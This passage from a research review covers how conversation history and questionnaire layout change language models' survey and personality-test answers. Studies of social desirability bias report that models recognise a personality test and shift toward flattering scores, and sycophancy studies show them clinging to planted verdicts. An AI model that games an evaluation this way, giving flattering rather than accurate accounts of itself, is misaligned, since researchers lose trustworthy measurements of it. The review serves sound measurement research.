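The second was the pair about racial hostility. Unlike the Americans' answers, the model's two answers moved in opposite directions, by 22 and 19 points. Nearly all the movement came from one of the two letter assignments.

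Most of these results come from cases where the model was almost certain of its answer. Kang called a pair saturated if the model put more than 99% probability on one answer in over half of the readings. 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated under the direct instruction, and 7 of 8 under the survey persona.

Saturation, where the probability of an answer is close to 0 or 1, makes an order effect look all-or-nothing. If an earlier answer lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 6, a model that starts with a 99.99% probability of "yes" falls to 96%, a loss of 4 points. The same shift takes a model that starts at 99% down to 20%, a loss of 79 points, even though a user would hardly notice the difference between the two starting points.

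Individual people can be just as certain, but a poll still shows small shifts because its respondents differ and only those who are close to undecided change their answers. A saturated model is more like a single respondent than like a poll. Comparing its 50-point shift with Gallup's 7-point shift therefore sets one respondent's change against an average over hundreds of people.

The equality also becomes a weak test when every answer is certain. The two answers then either always disagree or never do, so $D_{AB}$ and $D_{BA}$ can only be 0 or 1 and will often be equal by chance.

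The Clinton and Gore questions show that resembling people would mean little here. Kang's appendix identifies the pair only indirectly, as a 1997 yes-or-no item whose British counterpart has Blair as question A and Brown as question B. If Clinton is question A, like Blair, he lost 28 points when his question came second, and Gore gained 46. Among Gallup's respondents, Clinton gained and Gore lost. The British version shifted in the same direction as the Gallup poll, with Blair up and Brown down. If the item file instead lists Gore first, both pairs match the human direction, but the shifts are still several times as large as the human ones.

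The letters matter at least as much as the names. For the Clinton and Gore pair, $D_{AB} - D_{BA}$ was −56 points with one letter assignment and +92 with the other, so the average of +18 is far from both. Across the 13 pairs with letters, swapping them changed the conclusion about whether the equality held in four cases. In eight, it changed either the difference in disagreement or the total size of the two shifts by more than 30 points. When two options are nearly certain to win or lose, a small preference for a letter can decide which one wins. Averaging over both assignments keeps that preference from favoring only one option, but it can also produce a moderate number that the model gave under neither assignment.

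The survey persona changed many of the answers but did not make them more varied. One pair from 1979, probably the abortion questions, showed almost no order effect under the direct instruction. Under the persona, the model's two answers always matched in one order and always disagreed in the other.

Kang also tested for what physicists call contextuality, which here would mean that the link between the two answers changed by more than the shifts in the separate answers could explain. Under the direct instruction, 16 pairs stayed within that limit and two were undecided. Under the persona, five stayed within it and three were undecided. No pair gave firm evidence of anything beyond an ordinary order effect, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the model is "quantum-like" in any useful sense.

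It is unclear why the answers were so certain. Training a model to follow instructions may make its replies less varied, and asking for a single letter may reduce the variation further. The model may also have strong preferences on some of these questions. Separating these possible causes would require asking the same questions in other reply formats and testing the same model before and after its instruction training, neither of which Kang did.

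A test of one small model on 18 English question pairs under two prompts cannot establish how common saturation is in other models. Repeated runs still come from a single respondent, so Kang suggests combining different personas or different models, which would at least vary as respondents do. A study that did this would need to report the results for each persona or model separately, because violations in opposite directions can cancel out, and the combined figure would then satisfy the equality.

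## Questionnaires given item by item or all at once

Kang's conversations had two questions each, but personality and value questionnaires often have a hundred or more. A researcher who gives one to a language model therefore has to decide how much of it the model can read while answering each item (a single question or statement). *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software tool for such studies, distinguishes three layouts.

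In the single-item layout, each item goes into a fresh context. In the sequential layout, the items follow one another in one conversation, so by item 10 the context holds the first nine items and the model's answers to them. In the battery layout, one prompt lists every item and the model answers them all in one reply, so it has read the whole questionnaire before it answers the first item. It still writes its answers in order, so later answers can depend on earlier ones, as in the sequential layout.

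The battery is the cheapest layout to run. When Kreutner and colleagues put 16 questions to Llama-3.3-70B, the battery used 723 input tokens per simulated respondent and the single-item layout used 4,288. The sequential layout used 8,216 because the software re-sent the growing transcript with every question. A researcher could easily choose a layout to save money without thinking of it as part of the measurement.

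### Scores that shift as the prompt gets longer

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers varied how many items a model read together by splitting the test into batches and opening a fresh context for each batch. GPT-4's average scores over 30 runs changed as follows.

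| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction people generally prefer, up on the first four traits and down on neuroticism, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The last column shows each shift divided by the spread of scores among people. The average was 1.20, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above about 88% of it.

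The other models shifted less. With ten items per prompt instead of one, the average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models tended to shift more.

Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise a personality test and then try to look good. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, against 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. This shows only that a model can name the test when asked. A second experiment is more convincing because it changes the supposed cause directly. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and gave it a single item, its scores shifted about as much as when it was given five items without being told.

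A batch of twenty items shows the model that it is being tested, but it also gives the model up to nineteen of its own earlier answers to match. A prompt with one personality item among nineteen unrelated questions would help separate these two explanations.

The shift stayed about the same when the researchers reworded the items, when they shuffled them fully or only within each trait, and when they varied the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) from 0 to 1.2. Only reversing the items made much difference. The average shift was 1.15 standard deviations when agreeing with an item always counted in favour of the trait, but fell to 0.54 when agreeing always counted against it.

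A growing tendency to agree does not seem to explain that gap. It would raise scores in one version and lower them in the other, so the original questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have shifted by an amount between the two. Its shift was 1.22, which is outside that range. The reversed items contained negations, which GPT-4 may have handled differently.

The single-item scores are not necessarily more accurate than the batch scores. GPT-4's single-item scores all lie within 0.64 points of 3, the neutral midpoint. A model that sees each statement about itself in isolation may answer neutrally, or it may agree with both a statement and its opposite. Either habit produces an average near 3 and reveals little about the trait.

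### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on models from 2025 or 2026 while varying only the number of items per prompt, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Newer studies have, however, examined parts of the explanation.

Later models have the knowledge that the explanation requires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, a 2025 paper on 21 models and four common questionnaires, found that the models could recall items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. Models also favour desirable answers when prompt length stays the same. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), three models playing American survey respondents gave more weight to desirable answers than the real respondents did.

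*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known traits, answering once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, every model's answers shifted clearly in the desirable direction on every trait (45 out of 45 comparisons).

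The researchers then paired statements that were almost equally desirable and asked which one fitted the person better. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically clear. It recovered the invented people's traits somewhat less well, but most correlations stayed at 0.5 or above. The experiment shows that recent models can produce a flattering profile on request. Salecha and colleagues tested whether a long questionnaire is enough to make them do so, but Okada and colleagues did not.

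### Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the single-item layout with the sequential one. Seven models rated how accurately 120 statements described them, on a five-point scale. Each model took the test three times under each condition. In one condition, all three runs had the same setup. In the others, the researchers changed the temperature, the wording or order of the answer options, the instructions, or the wording of the items. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs. The table gives this figure first without the conversation history and then with it.

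| Model | Options reworded | Options reordered | Instructions reworded | Items reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12 → 70 | 12 → 59 | 26 → 21 | 72 → 60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69 → 93 | 45 → 91 | 53 → 33 | 54 → 85 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 59 → 76 | 37 → 41 | 46 → 66 | 58 → 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25 → 34 | 24 → 43 | 26 → 33 | 28 → 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 → 46 | 8 → 26 | 39 → 17 | 55 → 51 |
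| Llama-3.3-70B | 49 → 83 | 33 → 36 | 13 → 77 | 47 → 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 62 → 37 | 54 → 67 | 43 → 43 | 54 → 63 |

The history usually made answers more repeatable. Including the temperature condition, exact agreement rose in 26 of 35 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. It rose most for Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions, followed by GPT-3.5-Turbo with reworded options, where it went from 11.67% to 70%. The history raised agreement for all seven models only when the options were reordered.

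Sandhan and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo only its most recent answers, then gradually increased the number. The more answers it saw, the closer its scores came to those with the full history. They conclude that earlier answers act as worked examples that the model follows when answering the next item.

The history also changed the measured personality profiles, most for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and less for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-1.5-Flash. For the GPT models, both layouts gave fairly repeatable results, but the profiles differed between layouts.

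Sandhan and colleagues also tried three item orders in the sequential layout: random, grouped by trait, and a fixed rotation through the five traits. The profiles of the two GPT models stayed about the same, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait.

A further experiment suggests why these models differed. Without intervention, the models chose the neutral middle option only two or three times in 120 items. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that the model appeared to have chosen it every time. The GPT models picked it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B picked it every time. When a model follows its own earlier answers this closely, its later answers will probably depend on which items come first.

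Repeatable answers do not guarantee a repeatable profile. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the history raised exact agreement in four of the five conditions that changed something. Yet a separate measure of how well the three five-trait profiles matched fell in all five. One possible reason is that answers in a single conversation go wrong together. Suppose a trait score averages $k$ answers, each with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the score is then

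$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

With 24 answers per trait and independent errors, the standard error of the mean score is about $0.20\sigma$. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, it is $0.48\sigma$, more than twice as much. When one early answer differs between runs and shifts the later ones in the same direction, the errors no longer cancel out. A hundred answers from one conversation can therefore provide much less information than a hundred answers from separate ones.

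All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the one reasoning model in the paper, DeepSeek-R1, behaved differently. Its exact agreement fell from 64% to 14% when it kept the history. According to Sandhan and colleagues, it sometimes tried to guess the pattern the user expected, sometimes matched its earlier answers and sometimes followed the majority of them. They left it out of the main comparison. Many current models also reason before they answer, so whether history makes them more consistent needs to be tested.

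### Layout and resemblance to human respondents

When a model plays a particular person, a researcher can check its answers against that person's. Kreutner and colleagues made this comparison with ten open models, each of which played 7,530 participants in an American election survey and rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Three runs in each of the three layouts produced 10.8 million answers.

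The layout hardly affected how well the models predicted individuals' answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average error was 17.9 points in the single-item layout, 18.2 in the sequential one and 17.7 in the battery. The layout had more effect on how closely the models' answers matched those of groups, such as moderate Hispanic women. The researchers measured this match with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of answers would have to move to become the other. For the same model, this distance fell from 14.7 in the single-item layout to 14.2 in the sequential one and 13.6 in the battery.

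A model's error on individual ratings can differ from its error on the group's distribution of ratings. For example, if two people give ratings of 30 and 70, a model that predicts 50 for both is wrong by 20 points each time, and its distribution is also off by 20 points. A model that predicts 70 for the first person and 30 for the second is wrong by 40 points each time, but its distribution matches theirs exactly. A better match to a group's distribution is therefore not evidence that the model predicts individuals accurately.

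The sequential layout matched groups better than the single-item layout in nine of the ten models, and the battery did so in eight. For the small model gemma-3-4b, single items were best. The gain was largest for feelings towards gay men and lesbians, where Llama-3.3-70B moved towards the middle of the scale, where human answers also clustered, when the prompt included the other questions. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as a default for surveys with long descriptions of each person, provided researchers test it on their own model and task.

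Results from related studies are mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, grouped similar questions into batches for four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. Batching generally predicted people's answers more accurately than asking one question per prompt, and used less than half the tokens. Some of the gain may come from extra evidence about the person, because each batch also pooled that person's real answers, which the software would otherwise have divided among separate prompts. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports that showing a model its earlier answers captured the relationships between answers better than training it on single questions, but usually matched the distribution of answers to each question less well.

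### Scoring several qualities together or separately

Layout affects a model's answers even when the model is judging something other than itself. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked four models to score one description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team, finances and viability. The models scored each criterion in a separate prompt in one condition and all ten in a single reply in the other. The researchers collected 30 sets of scores for each model in each condition.

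Of the 40 comparisons, 31 showed a statistically significant difference between separate and joint scoring. Most differences were modest, but GPT-4o's scores for how well the summary was structured differed by 15 points. GPT-5, a more capable model, was still affected on eight of the ten criteria, and its scores for the business's products differed by almost 10 points.

Changing the order of the criteria within the joint prompt affected the newer models less. It shifted all ten scores for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by up to about 12 points, but only five for GPT-5, by no more than 4.5 points. GPT-5's scores still depended on whether it scored the criteria together or separately, so a study that only shuffled its items could have missed this larger effect.

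All these figures come from a single business description and may not hold for others. There is also no correct score to show which layout was more accurate. A joint prompt might help a model keep the criteria apart, because it shows that another question already covers the finances. But it might equally let a good impression on one criterion affect the score on the next. Camuffo and colleagues advise separate prompts when a study needs independent scores.

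### Why consistent answers need not be true

Sandhan and colleagues call consistency a fundamental human trait and argue that personality tests for models should include the conversation history. But a more repeatable profile is not necessarily closer to what the model is really like, because copying earlier answers also produces consistency.

Imagine a model with no leaning at all on a series of yes-or-no questions about its values. In fresh contexts it answers each one at random, so any two answers match half the time. Now suppose that all the questions come in one conversation, and that with probability 0.9 the model repeats its previous answer and otherwise answers at random. Neighbouring answers then match with probability

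$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

If the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny preference for "yes" in the first answer is enough to produce nearly the same series of answers in every run. The model therefore looks as if it holds firm values, even though it hasn't gained any.

*Position* (2025) describes 100 runs of a 60-item personality test in which GPT-4 kept its earlier answers in context. It gave the same answer all 100 times on 18 of the items, even though its tokens were sampled at random. This consistency could come from a stable disposition or from the influence of earlier answers, and repeating the same conversation cannot distinguish between the two.

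The CAPE study provides a better check because it compares the models' answers with an outside standard, human ratings of fictional characters' personalities. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 characters from works such as *Harry Potter*. With the history, exact agreement between runs rose from 35% to 51% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 35% to 48% for GPT-4-Turbo. The average error against the human ratings fell only from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.21. The history therefore made the answers more consistent but brought them only slightly closer to the human ratings.

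Pairs of opposite statements also test consistency, since someone who agrees with "You distrust people" should disagree with "You trust what people say". In the CAPE study, the models were consistent on 38 pairs of similar statements but less consistent on 73 pairs of opposite ones. A model that agreed with every statement would show the same pattern.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a formal test. They write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

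$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is a tendency to give high or low answers whatever the item says, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. If $R_f$ is the average answer to the ordinary items and $R_r$ the average answer to the reversed ones, the two tendencies can be estimated as

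$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m.$$

A model that answers 4 to every item about neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5 would have an estimated trait of 3, which is neutral, and a response bias of 1. It would score 4 for neuroticism on a questionnaire with only ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", and 2 on one with only reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". Its answers would be perfectly consistent within each questionnaire.

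Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five test, presenting each item in a fresh context. Among 20,993 people, those who scored high on the ordinary items for a trait tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81. The researchers estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

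This bias also makes reliability figures misleading. Psychologists often report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, and they usually regard 0.7 as adequate. On 29 personality and risk measures, the models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 where few or no items were reversed, and around zero or below where about half were. Open models showed the same pattern whether they could see the preceding items or answered each item in a fresh context. The ten proprietary models, which the researchers tested only in fresh contexts, showed less bias, but still some.

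The study treats each model as one respondent, so it mainly shows that the differences between models' scores are unreliable. Individual models could still have stable leanings. The study is also compatible with the result of Salecha and colleagues, because a shift that all models share adds nothing to the differences between them. Their paper contains an example of reliability without validity. Alpha was above 0.8 for each trait scale, yet GPT-4's scores moved by more than a human standard deviation when the prompt got longer. A researcher could not have used the high alpha to decide which of the two profiles to believe.

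Some of the consistency may come from models recognising what an item measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models became less consistent across items about the same value when the wording gave fewer clues to what the value was. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of direct statements about a trait barely correlated with their answers to scenarios written to measure the same trait (−0.07 on average). Whether either predicts behaviour is a separate question.

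Models can also follow instructions to be consistent or inconsistent with earlier answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested models by showing them half of a person's survey answers and having them predict the rest. Four differently worded instructions to be consistent gave similar results. When models saw the same history but were told to contradict it, their predictions matched the person's real answers less often than chance.

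Reversed items can catch a model that copies a letter or number from one answer to the next, but not one that infers a character from its first few answers and answers the rest as that character would. Such a model would answer opposite statements consistently and might give the same profile in every run, even if the character came from whichever item was first. To detect this, a researcher has to change the early answers and see whether the later ones change to match, or ask the later items again without the early answers in the conversation.

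## Planted histories and the model's own earlier answers

Researchers can test whether earlier answers change a later one by writing the earlier answers into the transcript themselves. They keep the system prompt, the final question and its options fixed, and vary only the earlier question-and-answer turns. Kang and Armstrong each planted a single answer. In other experiments, researchers plant dozens of answers, or let the model write its own history and then compare conversations that went differently.

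A planted history allows two comparisons. One is the difference $\Delta$ from the opening section, between the answer after a history and the answer in a fresh context. The other is between the answers after two different histories, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$p(a \mid q, h_1) - p(a \mid q, h_2).$$

Comparing a history with a fresh context measures everything the history changes, including the effect of having any earlier turns at all, while comparing two histories measures only the effect of their differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model approves a plan 40% of the time in a fresh context and 60% of the time after ten turns in which it mostly said "yes". If approval reaches 65% after ten turns of mostly "no", the earlier "yes" answers can't be what raised it, even though the first comparison alone would suggest a habit of agreeing.

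### After a run of verdicts

Temkit used both kinds of comparison on 12 models, with 84,088 calls. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items: whether some code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. None of the items concerned the model's values. Each item appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items of the same kind. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly balanced.

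The bias score, Temkit's estimate of $\Delta$, tracks the answer "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced histories and the answer "yes" after mostly-"yes" ones. A positive score after a lopsided history therefore means that the model conformed to it. The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points, with a standardised effect size of d = −0.17. By the paper's formula, this negative average means that the answers moved towards "yes", but Temkit presents it as conformity and writes that histories pushed the models towards "no".

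After mostly-"no" histories, the average score was −0.113, meaning "no" became 11 points less common. Balanced histories made "no" 10 points less common, and mostly-"yes" histories made "yes" 5 points more common. Two other results in the paper fit this reading. When Temkit read the token probabilities of two small models on the code questions, both kinds of lopsided history raised the probability of "yes" above its starting level of 13% or 14%. The paper also lists five rude or inflammatory comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten fresh runs but appropriate in all ten runs after a mostly-"no" history.

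The table shows how many percentage points "yes" rose or fell for each kind of item. The figures for all items combined come directly from the average scores. The others are approximate and are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients and its averages for each kind of item.

| Earlier verdicts | All items | Clearly good items | Ambiguous items | Clearly bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
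| mostly "no" | +11 | +14 | +21 | −1 |
| balanced | +10 | +14 | +16 | 0 |
| mostly "yes" | +5 | +12 | +4 | 0 |

The rate of "yes" answers for clearly good items rose 12 to 14 points regardless of the earlier verdicts. The models seem to have been too strict in a fresh context, and a few judged examples made them less so. For ambiguous items, the earlier verdicts had a contrast effect, with "yes" about 17 points more common after mostly "no" verdicts than after mostly "yes" verdicts. The rate for clearly bad items hardly changed.

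Temkit also divides the results by whether the majority of earlier verdicts matched the item's expected answer. The average score was +0.055 when it matched and −0.116 when it didn't. The negative score means that the models' answers moved away from the majority. The paper describes this as resisting the history, but a model that simply resisted would score 0. Temkit coded the ambiguous items as "yes", so "yes" was the expected answer for two-thirds of all items. Both scores mainly reflect answers to those items moving towards "yes".

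The contrast may come from the items in the history rather than from the verdicts on them. Every planted verdict was accurate, so a series of "no" verdicts also meant a series of terrible items, such as threats, dangerously insecure code and deep-fried butter. A rude comment may look mild after several threats, much as Schwarz and Bless would predict for a person who judges it against the threats. Since Temkit never planted a "yes" on bad code, the experiment can't separate the two influences.

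The effect was larger where the model was unsure. Temkit ran each item ten times in a fresh context and found d = −0.15 on items where the answers all agreed and −0.36 where they were most evenly split. The size of the shift, ignoring its direction, also correlated at 0.47 with the model's uncertainty. Some of that correlation must be due to chance, because if a model says "yes" half the time, two batches of ten answers differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when the history has no effect.

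Longer histories didn't produce larger shifts. Five turns had about the same effect as fifty, and the correlation between length and score was below 0.01. The effect may level off before five turns, but Temkit tested no lengths between zero and five. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception. From 5 to 50 turns, its token probability for "yes" rose by a further 4 points when the history was mostly "no" and by a further 13 points when it was mostly "yes".

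Temkit also concludes that the position of the lopsided turns doesn't matter. In 50-turn conversations with two small models, five "no"-heavy turns gave average scores of −0.36 when placed at the start, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when spread out. But the other 45 turns were balanced, and a fully balanced 50-turn history gave those models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, averaging about −0.38. The five "no"-heavy turns may therefore have had no effect, in which case their position could not have mattered.

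The effect seems to require earlier judgments, not just earlier text. When Temkit replaced the balanced verdicts with 50 factual exchanges, such as one about the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05, a value chance could explain, and Llama 3.2 3B's from −0.45 to −0.18.

The size of the average is uncertain because 7% of the replies contained no clear "yes" or "no". Depending on how those replies are counted, d could range from about −0.03, if all had gone against the effect, to about −0.32, if all had gone with it, though neither extreme is likely. Among the models, d was −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because its average score was positive (+0.025, or d = +0.19), although the formula defines a positive score as conforming.

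The histories changed the most common answer in 15% of the combinations of model, item and history, which is a problem for anyone who has a model judge many items in one conversation, whatever the cause. But the experiment is poor evidence that models repeat their own verdicts, because on the items where the verdicts made a difference, a run of "no" made another "no" less likely.

### After the model's own refusal

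*Old Habits Die Hard* tested three open models on six sets of questions, in conversations where the history contained each model's own earlier answers. Each conversation had 20 turns, counting both sides. The paper tracks whether a model made up a fact, refused a request or deferred to the user. For each behaviour, it estimates the probability that a turn with the behaviour is followed by another, and the probability that a turn without it is followed by another without it. If the previous turn made no difference, the two probabilities would add up to 1. Any excess over 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after a turn with it than after a turn without it.

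Most conversations in the study put similar questions next to each other, which could by itself produce repetition. The paper reports two checks for this. One shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. The other, run only on Llama-3.1-8B, compared answers to the same question depending on whether the model had shown the behaviour in the previous turn. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the behaviour was after a turn that contained it.

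| Behaviour and question set | Similar neighbours (three models) | Shuffled (three models) | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Made-up facts, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Failing to back a correct but unsure user | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken self-declared expert | 14 | 6 | 13 |

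The questions themselves probably account for most of the 57- and 59-point figures for refusals. With the question held fixed, the previous refusal accounted for 17 points on one set and 5 on the other. A larger share of the effect remained for deference to the user, at 13 and 20 points, while whether the model made up facts barely depended on the previous turn.

Even the fixed-question figures may overstate the effect of the previous answer, because nobody assigned that answer at random. Something earlier in the conversation could have caused both refusals by making the model more cautious. Planting the refusal would rule this out.

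The paper also compares the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. For each behaviour, it measures the angle between the average activations at the start of answers that show the behaviour and the average at the start of answers that don't. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for deference and only 6 to 14 for made-up facts. Across models and question sets, larger angles went with more repetition (a correlation of 0.78). When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations moved through only about 77% of the angle on average. The paper calls this a geometric trap, in which the model's history keeps it from switching completely.

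When the questions were shuffled, the angles stayed about the same but the repetition nearly disappeared. A wide angle alone therefore can't make a model repeat itself, which counts against the trap as a full explanation. The angle may partly reflect how an answer begins, since a refusal usually opens with an apology, while a false date opens much like a true one. The paper acknowledges that it shows a correlation, not a cause.

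### How earlier words reach a later choice

*Lost with a Map* offers causal evidence, though it concerns users' travel and restaurant requirements, not models' opinions. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens when computing the next one. As the opening section described, eight models lost more than half their accuracy when the researchers blocked attention to the words where the user had stated a detail.

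In a second intervention, the researchers replaced the models' internal representation of one detail with that of a different detail from a matched conversation, leaving the visible transcript unchanged. The models then chose the substituted detail 58–67% of the time, up from 9–12%. Replacing the representations of unrelated text did not reverse their preference in this way.

The models also seem to look up the detail when they need it. A simple classifier could identify the detail at least 96% of the time from the activations at the original mention, but only 18–31% of the time from those three turns later, just before the model acted.

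When a user replaced one requirement with another, the old requirement still influenced the choice, though less than half as strongly as when it was current. Four turns after an update, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old requirement than on that of the new one. If models treat their own stated opinions the same way, telling a model to disregard an earlier answer may weaken its influence without removing it, but the study did not test this.

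### Asking the same question again

The simplest history is an earlier answer to the same question. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from 2024 each question 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in one conversation, shuffling the answer options each time. Some questions called for a random choice, some for a preference, and some had a correct answer.

When GPT-4o was asked to pick one of several options at random in a fresh context, it chose its favourite 77% of the time on average. When the question was repeated within one conversation, that fell to 29%. Asked for a random digit, it picked 7 about 70% of the time in fresh contexts but used all ten digits about equally when it could see its earlier picks. A model that ignored its history would have chosen its favourite equally often in both settings, so GPT-4o must have been using its earlier answers to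 avoid repeating itself.

Stated preferences moved less than random choices. The favourite answer's share fell by an average of 27 points across the eight models, compared with 41 for random choices. For GPT-4o, it fell from 89% to 68%. But when asked to vote for Trump or Biden in a virtual version of the 2024 American election, GPT-4o chose Biden every time in both conditions.

Vo and colleagues define the B-score of an answer as its share in fresh contexts minus its share in the conversation. They suggest that a score near zero on a question of opinion points to a genuine preference. The vote for Biden fits that interpretation, but it could also come from a model that copied its first answer 29 times. A high score is also ambiguous. A person asked "Which digit do you prefer?" for the tenth time may well assume that the questioner wants a new answer, and name another digit without having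 changed their mind.

Newer evidence on moral questions shows answers clustering rather than spreading out. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tests eleven models, most of them from 2026, on 240 short stories in which the narrator's action is either wrong or acceptable. The models first judged each story 21 times in fresh contexts. The researchers then placed one verdict in the transcript and asked for a final answer, with no objection from the user.

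Every model kept a planted minority verdict, one it gives less often in fresh contexts, more often than chance would predict. Suppose a model says "wrong" 80% of the time in fresh contexts, but the transcript contains a planted "acceptable". If the model ignored the transcript, it would switch to "wrong" 80% of the time. With a bare verdict planted, the models switched only 0.53 times as often as this calculation predicts, or about 42% of the time in this example. When the planted verdict came with a rationale written by the same model, the ratio fell to between 0.37 and 0.40, or roughly 31% of the time.

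Differences between the studies could explain why one found variety and the other found persistence. Repeating a question thirty times encourages variety more than repeating it once, and the moral follow-up asked the model to settle the matter. Giving the same verdict twice on one story is normal, but the less common verdict became surprisingly persistent once it was in the transcript. A researcher who collects one answer and then asks the model to confirm it will therefore overestimate how settled the model's view is.

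### Rating Putin after writing about him

The experiment that comes closest to showing a change of attitude uses a method from psychology. People who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often shift towards what they wrote, especially if they felt free to refuse. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o shifts in the same way.

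In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, it answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales. The prompt described this as an unrelated task and instructed the model to give its true perceptions instead of relying on the essay. The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025).

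Lehr and colleagues stress that the effect is far larger than in people, with d = 3.8 between the two kinds of essay. That comparison is misleading because d divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Repeated runs of one model under one prompt vary much less than people's views of Putin, so even a modest shift gives a very large d. The 1.5-point change is easier to interpret, and it is substantial on a seven-point scale.

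The second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o appeared free to choose which essay to write. Half the prompts ordered it to write a particular essay. The others said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average evaluation of Putin, in standard deviations across runs.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
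| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

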